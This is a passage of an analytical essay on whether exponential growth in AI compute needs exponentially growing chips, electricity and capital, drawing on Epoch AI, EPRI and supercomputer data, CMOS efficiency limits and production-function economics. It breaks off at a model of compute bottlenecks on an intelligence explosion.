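# Whether exponential growth in AI compute requires exponential growth in energy, chips and capital

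## The claim that the inputs to AI must grow together

The computing power that developers use to build their largest AI systems has grown exponentially for more than a decade. It requires chips, electricity to run them and money to pay for both. Many forecasters extend this growth several years into the future, assuming, openly or not, that all three will arrive fast enough to support it. This assumption combines two claims. The first is that computing power cannot keep growing exponentially unless the other inputs do too. The second is that the inputs will probably keep up, because computing power has grown this way for so long. People often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence.

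### What goes into AI progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with guidance from over 100 experts, names three drivers of progress in the most capable systems: compute, algorithms and data. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations done to train or run AI systems, or the capacity to do them. Better algorithms, which come out of research, reach the same performance with less compute. Data is the text, images and other material that developers train models on. Chips, electric power and capital are not on the list because they contribute mostly through compute, with capital buying the chips and electricity running them.

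Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years to do that, so developers run many chips in parallel. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

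Forecasters focus mostly on compute, partly because they can count it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split AI forecasting into how much compute there will be at a given time and how that compute will translate into capabilities. They call the first question more tractable because compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributed about two-thirds of language models' performance gains over the past decade to larger scale. This link between compute and performance reflects "scaling laws", which are measured relationships between compute, model size and performance. According to Bengio and colleagues, these laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though they are empirical regularities that could break down at untested scales.

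Compute can also replace some of the other inputs. In mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers, developers use compute to have models generate their own training data. All this makes compute convenient to forecast, but compute depends on a supply chain, so anyone who forecasts it is also implicitly forecasting chips, power and money.

### Growth factors and doubling times

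A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same multiple, called its annual growth factor, every year. With a factor *g*, the quantity after *t* years is *g*ᵗ times its starting value, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years. A company that starts with 1,000 chips and has a growth factor of 4 will have 4,000 chips after one year, 16,000 after two and 64,000 after three. Its chip count doubles every six months, since two doublings make a factor of four. The yearly additions get larger (3,000, then 12,000, then 48,000) while the factor stays at 4.

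A quantity grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor, greater than 1, in each period. Something that grows by 10% a year is therefore growing exponentially, with a doubling time of a little over seven years. Two quantities can both grow exponentially at very different rates, so the claim that the inputs must grow exponentially is weaker than the claim that they must grow as fast as compute.

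Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold). At that rate, it doubles roughly every five months.

### The requirement claim and the prediction claim

The requirement claim is that compute cannot keep growing exponentially unless energy, chips and capital do too. Its premises are:

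1. Every unit of compute takes some chips, some energy and some capital.
2. Compute per chip, per kilowatt-hour and per dollar grows by a smaller annual factor than total compute does, and will go on doing so.
3. Therefore the chips, energy and capital that go into AI must, in the long run, grow exponentially as well, each by the factor that efficiency leaves over.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, so the conclusion depends mostly on Premise 2. If total compute quadruples each year while compute per dollar doubles, spending has to double each year. If compute per dollar also quadrupled, spending could stay flat and the conclusion would be false for capital.

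The prediction claim is that, because compute has grown exponentially, the inputs it depends on can be expected to do so as well:

1. Compute has grown exponentially for more than a decade.
2. Over that time chips, energy and capital grew fast enough to support it.
3. Whatever made them grow will go on doing so at the pace that compute needs.
4. Therefore forecasters can expect the inputs to grow exponentially, and compute with them.

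The requirement claim and the prediction claim can each be true without the other. If compute growth needs exponentially more electricity and the grid cannot supply it, compute growth ends, so the requirement claim is true and the prediction claim is false. Alternatively, efficiency might improve so fast that compute could grow on a flat budget, while investors, pleased with their returns, still invest exponentially more money. The capital part of the prediction would then be true even though compute growth did not require the extra money.

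The requirement claim is also compatible with either continued growth or a slowdown in compute. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept it. The optimist expects compute to keep growing and infers that the inputs will be supplied, while the pessimist thinks an input is bound to run short and infers that compute growth will slow. They disagree about premise 3 of the prediction claim.

Past growth cannot settle that premise, because it shows only that the inputs were sufficient in the past. Still, extrapolation has a respectable record. Epoch AI tested its growth rates by projecting from GPT-3, a language model from May 2020 trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Growth of fourfold a year gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold gave 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. But those rates came from data that ran to 2024. As Epoch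 AI acknowledged, a forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose among rates between threefold and sevenfold a year. By March 2023, projections at those two rates differ by a factor of about ten.

The same analysis describes a case in which supply may already have slowed the trend. Growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI suggests, with little confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly until, at around 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. If this is right, the trend relied on spare capacity for years, and the curve showed no sign of the coming slowdown.

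OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* overview. In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the world total, and that their growth will depend more directly on total production once the top companies hold a much larger share. To keep up their old pace, they would then need total production to grow faster.

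In 2024, Epoch AI recommended growth of four- to fivefold a year as a baseline for expectations "before taking into account additional considerations such as possible bottlenecks or speed-ups". That is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but it leaves open whether premise 3 is true.

### Fuel, limits and ceilings

The claim that exponential growth requires exponentially growing inputs appears in its simplest form in a forum comment. In *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?*, a_e_r (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what people who argue for the importance of AI risk tend to get wrong about their professions. A user named TeddyW replied by describing four decades of watching transistors shrink. Line widths went from 1 micron to 5 nanometers, a factor of 200. That is about 16 reductions by a factor of 1.4, each of which took a great deal of money and effort.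 In TeddyW's view, exponential growth needs feedback and spare fuel, and "the fuel required to feed exponential growth also grows exponentially", so eventually either the feedback breaks or the fuel runs short.

This is a fair warning against treating a trend line as a law of nature, but the argument skips premise 2, because a process that keeps getting more efficient needs less input than its output suggests. TeddyW's example also supports the other side, since somebody did supply the money and the engineers for forty years.

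Christoph Hartmann's *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (2023) made a broader case, against the idea that an AI system could improve itself in a feedback loop until it far exceeded human intelligence. Hartmann wrote that everything that grows exponentially meets a limit, as bacteria do when they reach the side of the petri dish. He listed five constraints on AI: compute, algorithms, data, the pace of scientific progress and the unpredictability of the world. His central point was that anyone who predicts exponential growth has to show that no constraint will bind, whereas a sceptic needs just one, because "one is enough to limit it from growing exponentially".

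The asymmetry is real, and it is the essay's best point. It applies directly to compute if chips, power and capital are complements (inputs needed together), since a shortage of any one then holds back the total. But it shows only that growth ends at some point. Hartmann also wanted to show that the end was near, at roughly the level of human knowledge "give or take a magnitude", but his evidence for this was thin, and he called parts of his own reasoning hand-wavy. On compute, he relied on signs that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, was slowing. But Epoch AI found that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, and buyers can respond to slower progress in chips by buying more of them. On data, he assumed for the sake of argument that developers had already used 10% of all books and the internet.

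The commenters mostly accepted that a limit exists but disagreed about where it lies. Like Hartmann, Thomas Larsen expected an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens, but he thought it would level off far above human ability. He argued that humans learn from much less data than language models do, which proves that better algorithms are possible, and that neurons fire far more slowly than computers run. SteveZ agreed that the trends would not last forever but saw too little evidence to rule out any particular endpoint. He listed hardware improvements still in development, such as stacking chips in three dimensions, and said he would not bet against the trends lasting a few more decades. Marcel D thought the essay supported a title like "currently unsupported" rather than "myth". Hartmann conceded that the title was a bit of clickbait and that his section on algorithms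 was the weakest, but he maintained that a model with limited information to learn from would still be limited, even with unlimited compute.

This kind of dispute is hard to settle from the record because growth along an S-curve barely slows until it nears the ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, a quantity *x* with ceiling *K* grows at a rate proportional to 1 − *x*/*K*. At 1% of the ceiling it still grows at 99% of its full rate, so we can infer almost nothing from years of steady growth about where the ceiling is, except that it is not close. But at fivefold a year, a quantity whose ceiling is a thousand times its present level gets halfway there in about 4.3 years, and raising the ceiling another thousandfold adds only another 4.3. Hartmann could therefore misjudge the height of a ceiling on compute by a factor of a thousand and still be less than five years off about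 its date.

The limits that Hartmann expected quite soon have not yet stopped the growth in training compute. GPT-4 came out about two months before the essay, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with some 25 times as much compute. So far this supports his critics on the timing, but it does not affect the asymmetry.

In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* described the AI boom as a bet that the technology, demand for it, and society's ability to supply chips, power and data would all grow exponentially. The article is commentary and offers no measurements, but the idea of a joint bet is useful. If each of the three had an 80% chance of continuing to grow this way, independently of the others, all three would do so only about half the time. But the three are linked, because strong demand brings in capital, which pays for chips and power plants.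 Success in one therefore makes success in the others more likely, and a collapse in demand would hurt all of them. Axios listed environmental strain, a financial reversal and general disillusionment with AI as things that could end the run, and treated the number of doublings still to come as the open question.

Bengio and colleagues come closer to an answer because they draw on studies of the inputs themselves. They hold that exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around 2030. They calculate that, at the current rate, the largest models of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times more training compute than today's, which is five years of fivefold growth. (The summary of the same chapter gives 125-fold, or three years of such growth.) They also cite an analysis in which chip production could support training runs 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030,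 while the current trend would reach 10,000 times. That tenfold margin equals about seventeen months of fivefold annual growth.

They expect the largest runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. They think the power expansion under way in the United States will probably be enough for runs of around 10 gigawatts, but they don't claim it will be enough for the upper part of their range. They are less sure about money. They consider chip production unlikely to stop the trend before 2030 "if investment is sustained", but say nobody knows whether it will be, since companies might cut back sharply if the returns disappoint.

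"Technically feasible" therefore describes upper limits, not a forecast. Bengio and colleagues consider four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD and ranging from stalled progress to dramatic acceleration, and treat all of them as plausible. They compare continued progress to Moore's law, and a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. They also list gaps in the evidence, including whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital spending can keep pace with AI development, which matches premise 3 of the prediction claim almost word for word.

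## How growth in compute divides into chips, power, money and efficiency

The claim that exponential growth in AI compute requires exponential growth in energy, chips and capital depends on whether compute grows faster than chips improve. Three accounting identities make this comparison exact. They hold by definition, so people can dispute only the numbers that go into them.

### From operations to chips, watts and dollars

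The compute of a training run is the product of four terms:

> training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × duration

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, for 72 days on 16,000 H100 processors and used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster could have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Utilization was therefore around 40%.

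The second identity concerns power. A chip's energy efficiency is the number of floating-point operations it does per joule, which equals its FLOP/s per watt.

> power = training compute ÷ (energy efficiency × utilization × duration)

Including its share of cooling, networking and other equipment, an H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, so Llama's cluster needed about 27 megawatts. A run that takes twice as long needs half as many chips and half as much power at any moment but uses the same amount of energy, so it allows a smaller grid connection without reducing the electricity bill.

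The third identity covers the purchase of the chips:

> spending on chips = capacity ÷ price-performance

Capacity is the cluster's total FLOP/s, and price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the price of an H100 as about $30,000 in August 2023. At that price, Llama's chips would have cost about $480 million. The chips still work after the run ends, so analysts often charge the run only for the part of their useful life that it uses. This amortized cost, like energy, doesn't fall when a run gets longer.

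The terms multiply, so their annual growth factors do too. If compute grows fivefold a year and energy efficiency grows 1.4-fold, with utilization and duration constant, power has to grow about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4). Power stays flat only if efficiency also grows fivefold. Similarly, the growth in the number of chips equals the growth in compute divided by the growth in the speed of each chip.

If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, a developer with a fixed power supply could expand its compute by 40% a year by replacing its old chips. AI compute has grown much faster than that.

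### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI used the power identity to estimate what the largest training run of 2030 would need. It started from Llama 3.1 and assumed that training compute would keep growing about fourfold a year, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 5,000 times as much. It then allowed for three savings:

- Chips had gained about 1.28-fold a year in FLOP/s per watt since 2010, which comes to roughly 4x by 2030.
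- Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which take up half as many digits in the machine. An H100 handles them twice as fast, for another 2x.
- Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, for 3x.

Together these savings come to 24x. If compute grows 5,000-fold, power therefore grows about 200-fold, from 27 megawatts to about 6 gigawatts. Over six years, compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, the savings by about 1.7 and power by about 2.4.

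Only the hardware gains can continue for long. The switch from 16 to 8 bits happens once, and Epoch AI thought training runs were unlikely to exceed a year, since developers would want to start again with better methods. With the hardware gains alone, power would have to rise 1,250-fold, to about 34 gigawatts, or 3.3-fold a year. Even with all three savings, the electricity the 2030 run consumes would rise about 625-fold, three times as much as its power demand, because longer runs reduce power but not energy.

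There is now some evidence to compare with this forecast. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electric power research institute wrote with Epoch AI, puts GPT-4's training cluster of early 2023 at 22 megawatts and the cluster behind Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, at about 150 megawatts. Grok 3 took some 20 times as much compute as GPT-4 but only seven times as much power. The power used per unit of training compute therefore fell nearly threefold in two years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which matches the forecast. However, both power figures are estimates, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

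In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the power demand of the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year, while EPRI puts growth in training compute since 2018 at 4.2-fold a year. Together these figures imply that compute per unit of power grew about 1.9-fold a year. Leading AI chips had become 40% more efficient each year and training runs had lengthened by 26% to 50% a year, which would together produce a yearly gain of 1.8- to 2.1-fold. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that data centers have grown at a similar pace to the training runs, with the record for power capacity at a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year.

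The forecast has been fairly accurate for power so far but looks a little low for compute, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 rather than the predicted fourfold. The power savings from longer training runs are also shrinking. Epoch AI and EPRI expect durations to grow by only 10% to 20% a year through 2030, which would make power grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. If compute instead keeps growing fivefold a year, the middle values of their assumptions imply that power would grow about 3.1-fold a year. But they warn that the limit on duration might slow the growth of compute rather than speed up the growth of power.

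### The record of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a second check. It collects data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fits growth rates to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The table below shows these rates alongside figures for the systems at either end of the period: Summit, a US government machine for scientific research, and xAI's Colossus.

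| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Ratio | Annual growth factor, top-ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57 | 2.5 |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Performance per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 8 | 1.6 |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 | 2.0 |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 | 1.9 |

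More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to the growth in performance, since 1.6 × 1.6 is roughly 2.5. But power and cost grew faster than the number of chips. Power per chip rose by about 25% a year (2.0 / 1.6), and cost per chip rose by about 19%. Forecasts based only on chip counts will therefore underestimate the demand for electricity and capital.

Energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because owners adopted newer chips. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5%. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, so power should have grown about 1.9-fold (2.5 divided by 1.34), close to the 2.0-fold growth that Pilz and colleagues measured.

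This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They define a system's performance as the number of chips times their advertised speed, so that part of the identity is true by definition. When an owner had not disclosed a system's power requirement, they estimated it from the number and type of chips, so the power figures are not fully independent either. They also think their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and that their cost figures are within a factor of three of the true cost in nine cases out of ten. The overall pattern probably still holds, because the systems grew by far more than errors of that size.

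Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the fastest company-owned supercomputers grew about threefold a year, counting each system's best performance in any number format. Longer training runs increased compute by another factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2-fold annual growth, which matches the growth in training compute from 2018 to 2024 if utilization is held at 40%.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets

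In these figures, hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and performance 2.5-fold, so price-performance improved about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which converts multiplied factors into shares that add up, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance and cheaper computing for 30%. Pilz and colleagues also attribute the growth mainly to a surge in investment. They describe a loop in which investment paid for better systems, which produced more capable AI, which attracted users and more investment.

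Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, seem to contradict this. They conclude that the growth of computing capital has been "almost entirely driven" by the falling price of a FLOP/s. But they measured the total stock of US computing power, including office computers and bank servers. They took official statistics on US investment in computing over several decades, converted each year's dollars into FLOP/s at that year's prices, and subtracted depreciation. Spending on all that equipment grew slowly, so falling prices accounted for nearly all the growth in computing power.

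AI developers' budgets, by contrast, have grown two- to threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The price of computing fell at a broadly similar rate in both cases, but this accounted for nearly all of the sector's growth in compute and only a minor part of AI's. Douglas and Verstyuk at first assumed that AI's share of all computing was constant, but then pointed out that Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

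Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the amortized cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, against 1.9-fold for supercomputer hardware. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training runs and to research staff making up a growing part of the cost.

More recent figures are consistent with each other. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing fivefold compute growth by 1.49 implies that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch's estimate. But performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market, so a developer who had to expand in early 2024 funded nearly all of the growth with additional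 spending.

### When electricity use stayed nearly flat

The best counterexample to the claim that exponential growth in compute requires exponential growth in energy comes from the 2010s, when data centers' computing output grew exponentially with almost no extra electricity. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) examined data centers' worldwide electricity use from 2010 to 2018. It rose from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, or 6%, as co-author Jonathan Koomey reported in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Over the same period, the number of compute instances, which are virtual machines running on physical servers, grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

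In the power identity, growth in efficiency nearly cancelled growth in compute. Compute instances grew by about 26% a year, while the energy needed per instance fell by about 20% a year, so each kilowatt-hour supported 25% more instances than the year before.

Total electricity use stayed nearly flat mainly because of three changes. Servers became more efficient. Operators used virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several, so the number of servers grew by only 30%. Cooling and power conversion also wasted less electricity. According to figures from Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, the computing equipment's electricity use rose 41%, from 92 to 130 terawatt-hours, but use by everything else in the buildings fell from about 102 to 75 terawatt-hours, which offset most of that increase.

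Much of this was a one-time gain. In 2010, small traditional data centers hosted 79% of compute instances. By 2018, cloud providers hosted 89%, mostly in larger and better-run facilities. That shift is hard to repeat because only 11% of instances are left to move. Savings from reducing overhead are also limited. At the 2018 figures, eliminating all the electricity used for cooling and power conversion would have given a one-time saving of 37%, and data centers worldwide would still have needed 130 terawatt-hours.

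The evidence for the plateau is good but not conclusive. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) describes compute instances as a measure of the applications that servers host, which is not a count of arithmetic operations. The level of electricity use is also uncertain. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a page by a co-author of a review of 258 such estimates, gives a range for 2020 from 196 terawatt-hours (Masanet's group) to 400 (a rival model by Hintemann). *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) does show a plateau in the US, with use stable at about 60 terawatt-hours from 2014 to 2016 after minimal growth since about 2010. But this confirmation is only partly independent, because the 2020 paper's five authors all worked on the report too, and both studies build their totals up from equipment counts.

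The plateau in U.S. data center electricity use ended in 2017, when the total number of servers began to grow and servers with AI accelerators became common enough to noticeably affect the national total. Data centers used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Shehabi and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to accelerated servers, and note that many of the old efficiency measures were still saving energy.

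In 2020, Masanet's group was cautiously optimistic that efficiency could still improve enough to absorb one more doubling of computing demand, if industry and governments kept pushing for it. At the growth rate of the 2010s, that doubling would have taken three years. Even if the group was right, efficiency gains of that size would have offset growth only briefly once demand for AI took off.

The energy efficiency of AI chips has been improving by 26% to 40% a year, at least as fast as the 25% a year that kept electricity use flat in the 2010s. Gains of that size can offset output growth of 26% a year, but only a small part of today's fivefold growth in training compute. The plateau of the 2010s shows that computing can grow exponentially without using exponentially more energy, but it gives little reason to expect AI compute to grow at its present pace on a flat energy supply.

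### How much efficiency is left

Repeating the plateau at AI's growth rate would require unprecedented efficiency gains. By the measure Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 (a factor of about 1.6 a year), a pattern known as Koomey's law, and every 2.7 years since then (about 1.3 a year). Even the earlier rate would cover less than a third of fivefold annual compute growth, on a logarithmic scale.

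The energy efficiency of chips also has a limit. Ho and colleagues estimated it for processors built with CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all chips today. They split the energy of an operation into two parts. The first is the energy to switch transistors. A transistor must release a minimum amount of heat when it erases a bit (Landauer's principle), and it needs perhaps ten to a hundred times more energy than that to work reliably. The second is the energy to charge the wires between transistors, which depends on the length and number of the wires and on the square of the voltage. They set a plausible range for each quantity (for example, 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation) and drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges.

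The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. The estimate for 16-bit numbers was one-sixteenth of that, because multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times the circuitry. The 16-bit estimate leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement over an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising.

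If energy efficiency can improve 200-fold from the H100, chips would reach that limit about 16 years after the H100 at 40% a year, or about 22 years after it at 28%. Those gains could last a long time for a data center whose computing needs grow slowly, but compute that grows fivefold a year rises 200-fold in 3.3 years. Power could stay flat for only that long, even if engineers could deliver every remaining gain as soon as developers needed it. A 1,000-fold improvement would extend this to 4.3 years.

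Some researchers think efficiency has much less room to improve. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation and argues that progress is already flattening as chips approach it. An H100 needs about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so this limit would allow only a sevenfold gain, or about six years of improvement at 40% a year. But the paper cites Ho and colleagues in support, and their central estimate for the limit is about 3.4 femtojoules, some thirty times lower. They list roughly 150 femtojoules as the energy that arithmetic alone uses in current hardware, so the 100-femtojoule figure looks closer to what present circuits use than to a physical limit.

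Neither estimate covers every kind of computer. Ho and colleagues left out analog and optical computing, designs that merge memory with logic, and reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. Any of these could in principle exceed the limit, but adopting them would require the industry to abandon much of how it now builds processors. Ho and colleagues did not assess whether that is feasible.

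The energy limit also restricts how far the cost of computing can fall. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its purchase price. Even if chips were free, the electricity for a given amount of computing would still cost about one-eleventh of today's total. Further savings would have to come from better energy efficiency or cheaper power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its limit on operations per joule from Ho and colleagues and assumes that the price of electricity can fall as low as 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. It also cautions that other bottlenecks might stop the improvement before either limit is reached.

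## When one scarce input limits the whole

Accounting identities can be used to calculate how much power and money a given growth in compute takes, but the effect of one input growing more slowly than the others depends on whether the others can replace it. Chips and electricity are complements, because an H100 can't run without electricity and adding a second H100 doesn't help. Gas turbines and solar panels are closer to substitutes, because a data center can run on electricity from either.

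The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If electricity becomes 10% more expensive relative to chips and buyers respond by using 5% less electricity per chip, the elasticity is about 0.5. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

### Three production functions

A production function is a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. These are the three most common ones, for two inputs A and B with equal weights:

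> Fixed proportions (Leontief): output = min(A, B)
>
> Cobb–Douglas: output = A^½ × B^½
>
> Constant elasticity of substitution (CES): output = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With fixed proportions, output equals the smaller input, and any surplus of the other goes unused. In the Cobb–Douglas function, 1% more of either input always adds about 0.5% to output, however unequal the inputs are. The CES function spans the range between these cases, approaching fixed proportions as the elasticity of substitution, σ, approaches 0 and Cobb–Douglas as σ approaches 1.

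Suppose inputs A and B both start at 1, and A grows fourfold a year while B grows 1.5-fold. After five years, A is 1,024 and B is about 7.6.

| Production function | Elasticity | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Long-run annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 7.6 | 58 | 1.5 |
| CES | 0.5 | 15 | 115 | 1.5 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 88 | 7,776 | 2.4 |
| CES | 2 | 302 | 266,000 | 4 |

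With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B). After five years 1/A is about 0.001 and 1/B about 0.13, so from then on output stays close to twice B, no matter how fast A grows.

When the elasticity is below 1, output grows only as fast as the slowest input in the long run. If B stopped growing, output would approach a ceiling, which is twice its starting level when the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is exactly 1, output could double every year with B fixed if A quadrupled every year, because output rises with the square root of A. When the elasticity is above 1, output growth eventually approaches the growth rate of the fastest input.

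A bottleneck of this kind takes time to show. In the first year, output grows 2.2-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 2.4-fold with Cobb–Douglas, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. After ten years, output is 67 times larger with Cobb–Douglas.

Over a year or two, compute needs chips and electricity in nearly fixed proportions, because owners can do little to change how many watts a chip needs. Over longer periods, efficiency gains of 1.4-fold a year allow compute to grow 2.1-fold a year when the power supply grows 1.5-fold. Compute can therefore grow only as fast as the input with the smallest growth factor after efficiency gains. Money is different because it buys both chips and power, so a shortage of money limits both.

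### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth are similar complements in an AI chip. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses both to estimate how much text the world's newest chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It assumes that a batch of requests takes as long as the arithmetic or the data movement, whichever is longer. This is reasonable because a chip can do one layer's calculations while it loads the weights for the next. The assumption is the fixed-proportions function, expressed in time instead of output.

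If a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serves *n* users at once, and each user sends 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and gets 1,000 back, the arithmetic takes 1.5*n* milliseconds and moving the data takes 869 + 0.5*n* milliseconds. Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading all the model's weights once for every output token, which takes the same time for one user as for hundreds. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919, so doubling the rack's arithmetic speed would gain nothing. Above about 870 users, extra bandwidth wouldn't help because the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data.

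The input in shortest supply today will not necessarily limit growth in the long run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total arithmetic capacity for AI grows 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Where bandwidth is the scarcer input now, usable capacity can at first grow 4.1-fold a year. But bandwidth gains about 20% a year on arithmetic, so even a twofold shortage would disappear in less than four years. Arithmetic would then become the limit, and growth would fall to 3.4-fold a year.

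Epoch AI projected growth for both short and long requests and found almost no difference, with 3.4-fold a year fitting both. Long requests are typical of AI agents that write software. To produce each new token, the chips have to read back stored data about all the earlier tokens in the request. Users share each reading of the weights, but each has their own stored data, which is 16 times as large at 128,000 tokens as at 8,000. Long requests would therefore reach the memory limit first if the arithmetic didn't grow even faster with length. In Epoch AI's formula, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users for 25,000-token requests, compared with 869 for 8,000-token ones.

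Epoch AI compared the formula with 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model and found that it overestimated their speed about fivefold on average. The formula fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and only 30% of their advertised bandwidth. With this correction, the chips could produce between 500 million output tokens per second for the longest requests and 20 billion for the shortest. The proxies for demand are even rougher. They range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second and are growing about tenfold a year. If demand does outpace supply, Epoch AI expects large models to get more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

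Engineers can also change the proportions of arithmetic and bandwidth that a system uses. Kimi K2.6 stores its data about earlier tokens in compressed form, which takes three to four times as much arithmetic in one part of the model but much less bandwidth. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. One reading of the weights then yields several tokens, and total output rises 1.6- to 2-fold. Both techniques use more arithmetic, which is plentiful, to save bandwidth, which is scarce. The elasticity is close to zero with existing software but higher once engineers have had time to redesign the system.

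### Whether researchers can replace compute

A shortage of chips or power would matter less for AI progress if better algorithms could make up for it. In the most ambitious version of this idea, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without any new hardware. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the outcome depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers.

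Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model it as follows:

> rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(research compute, labor)^λ

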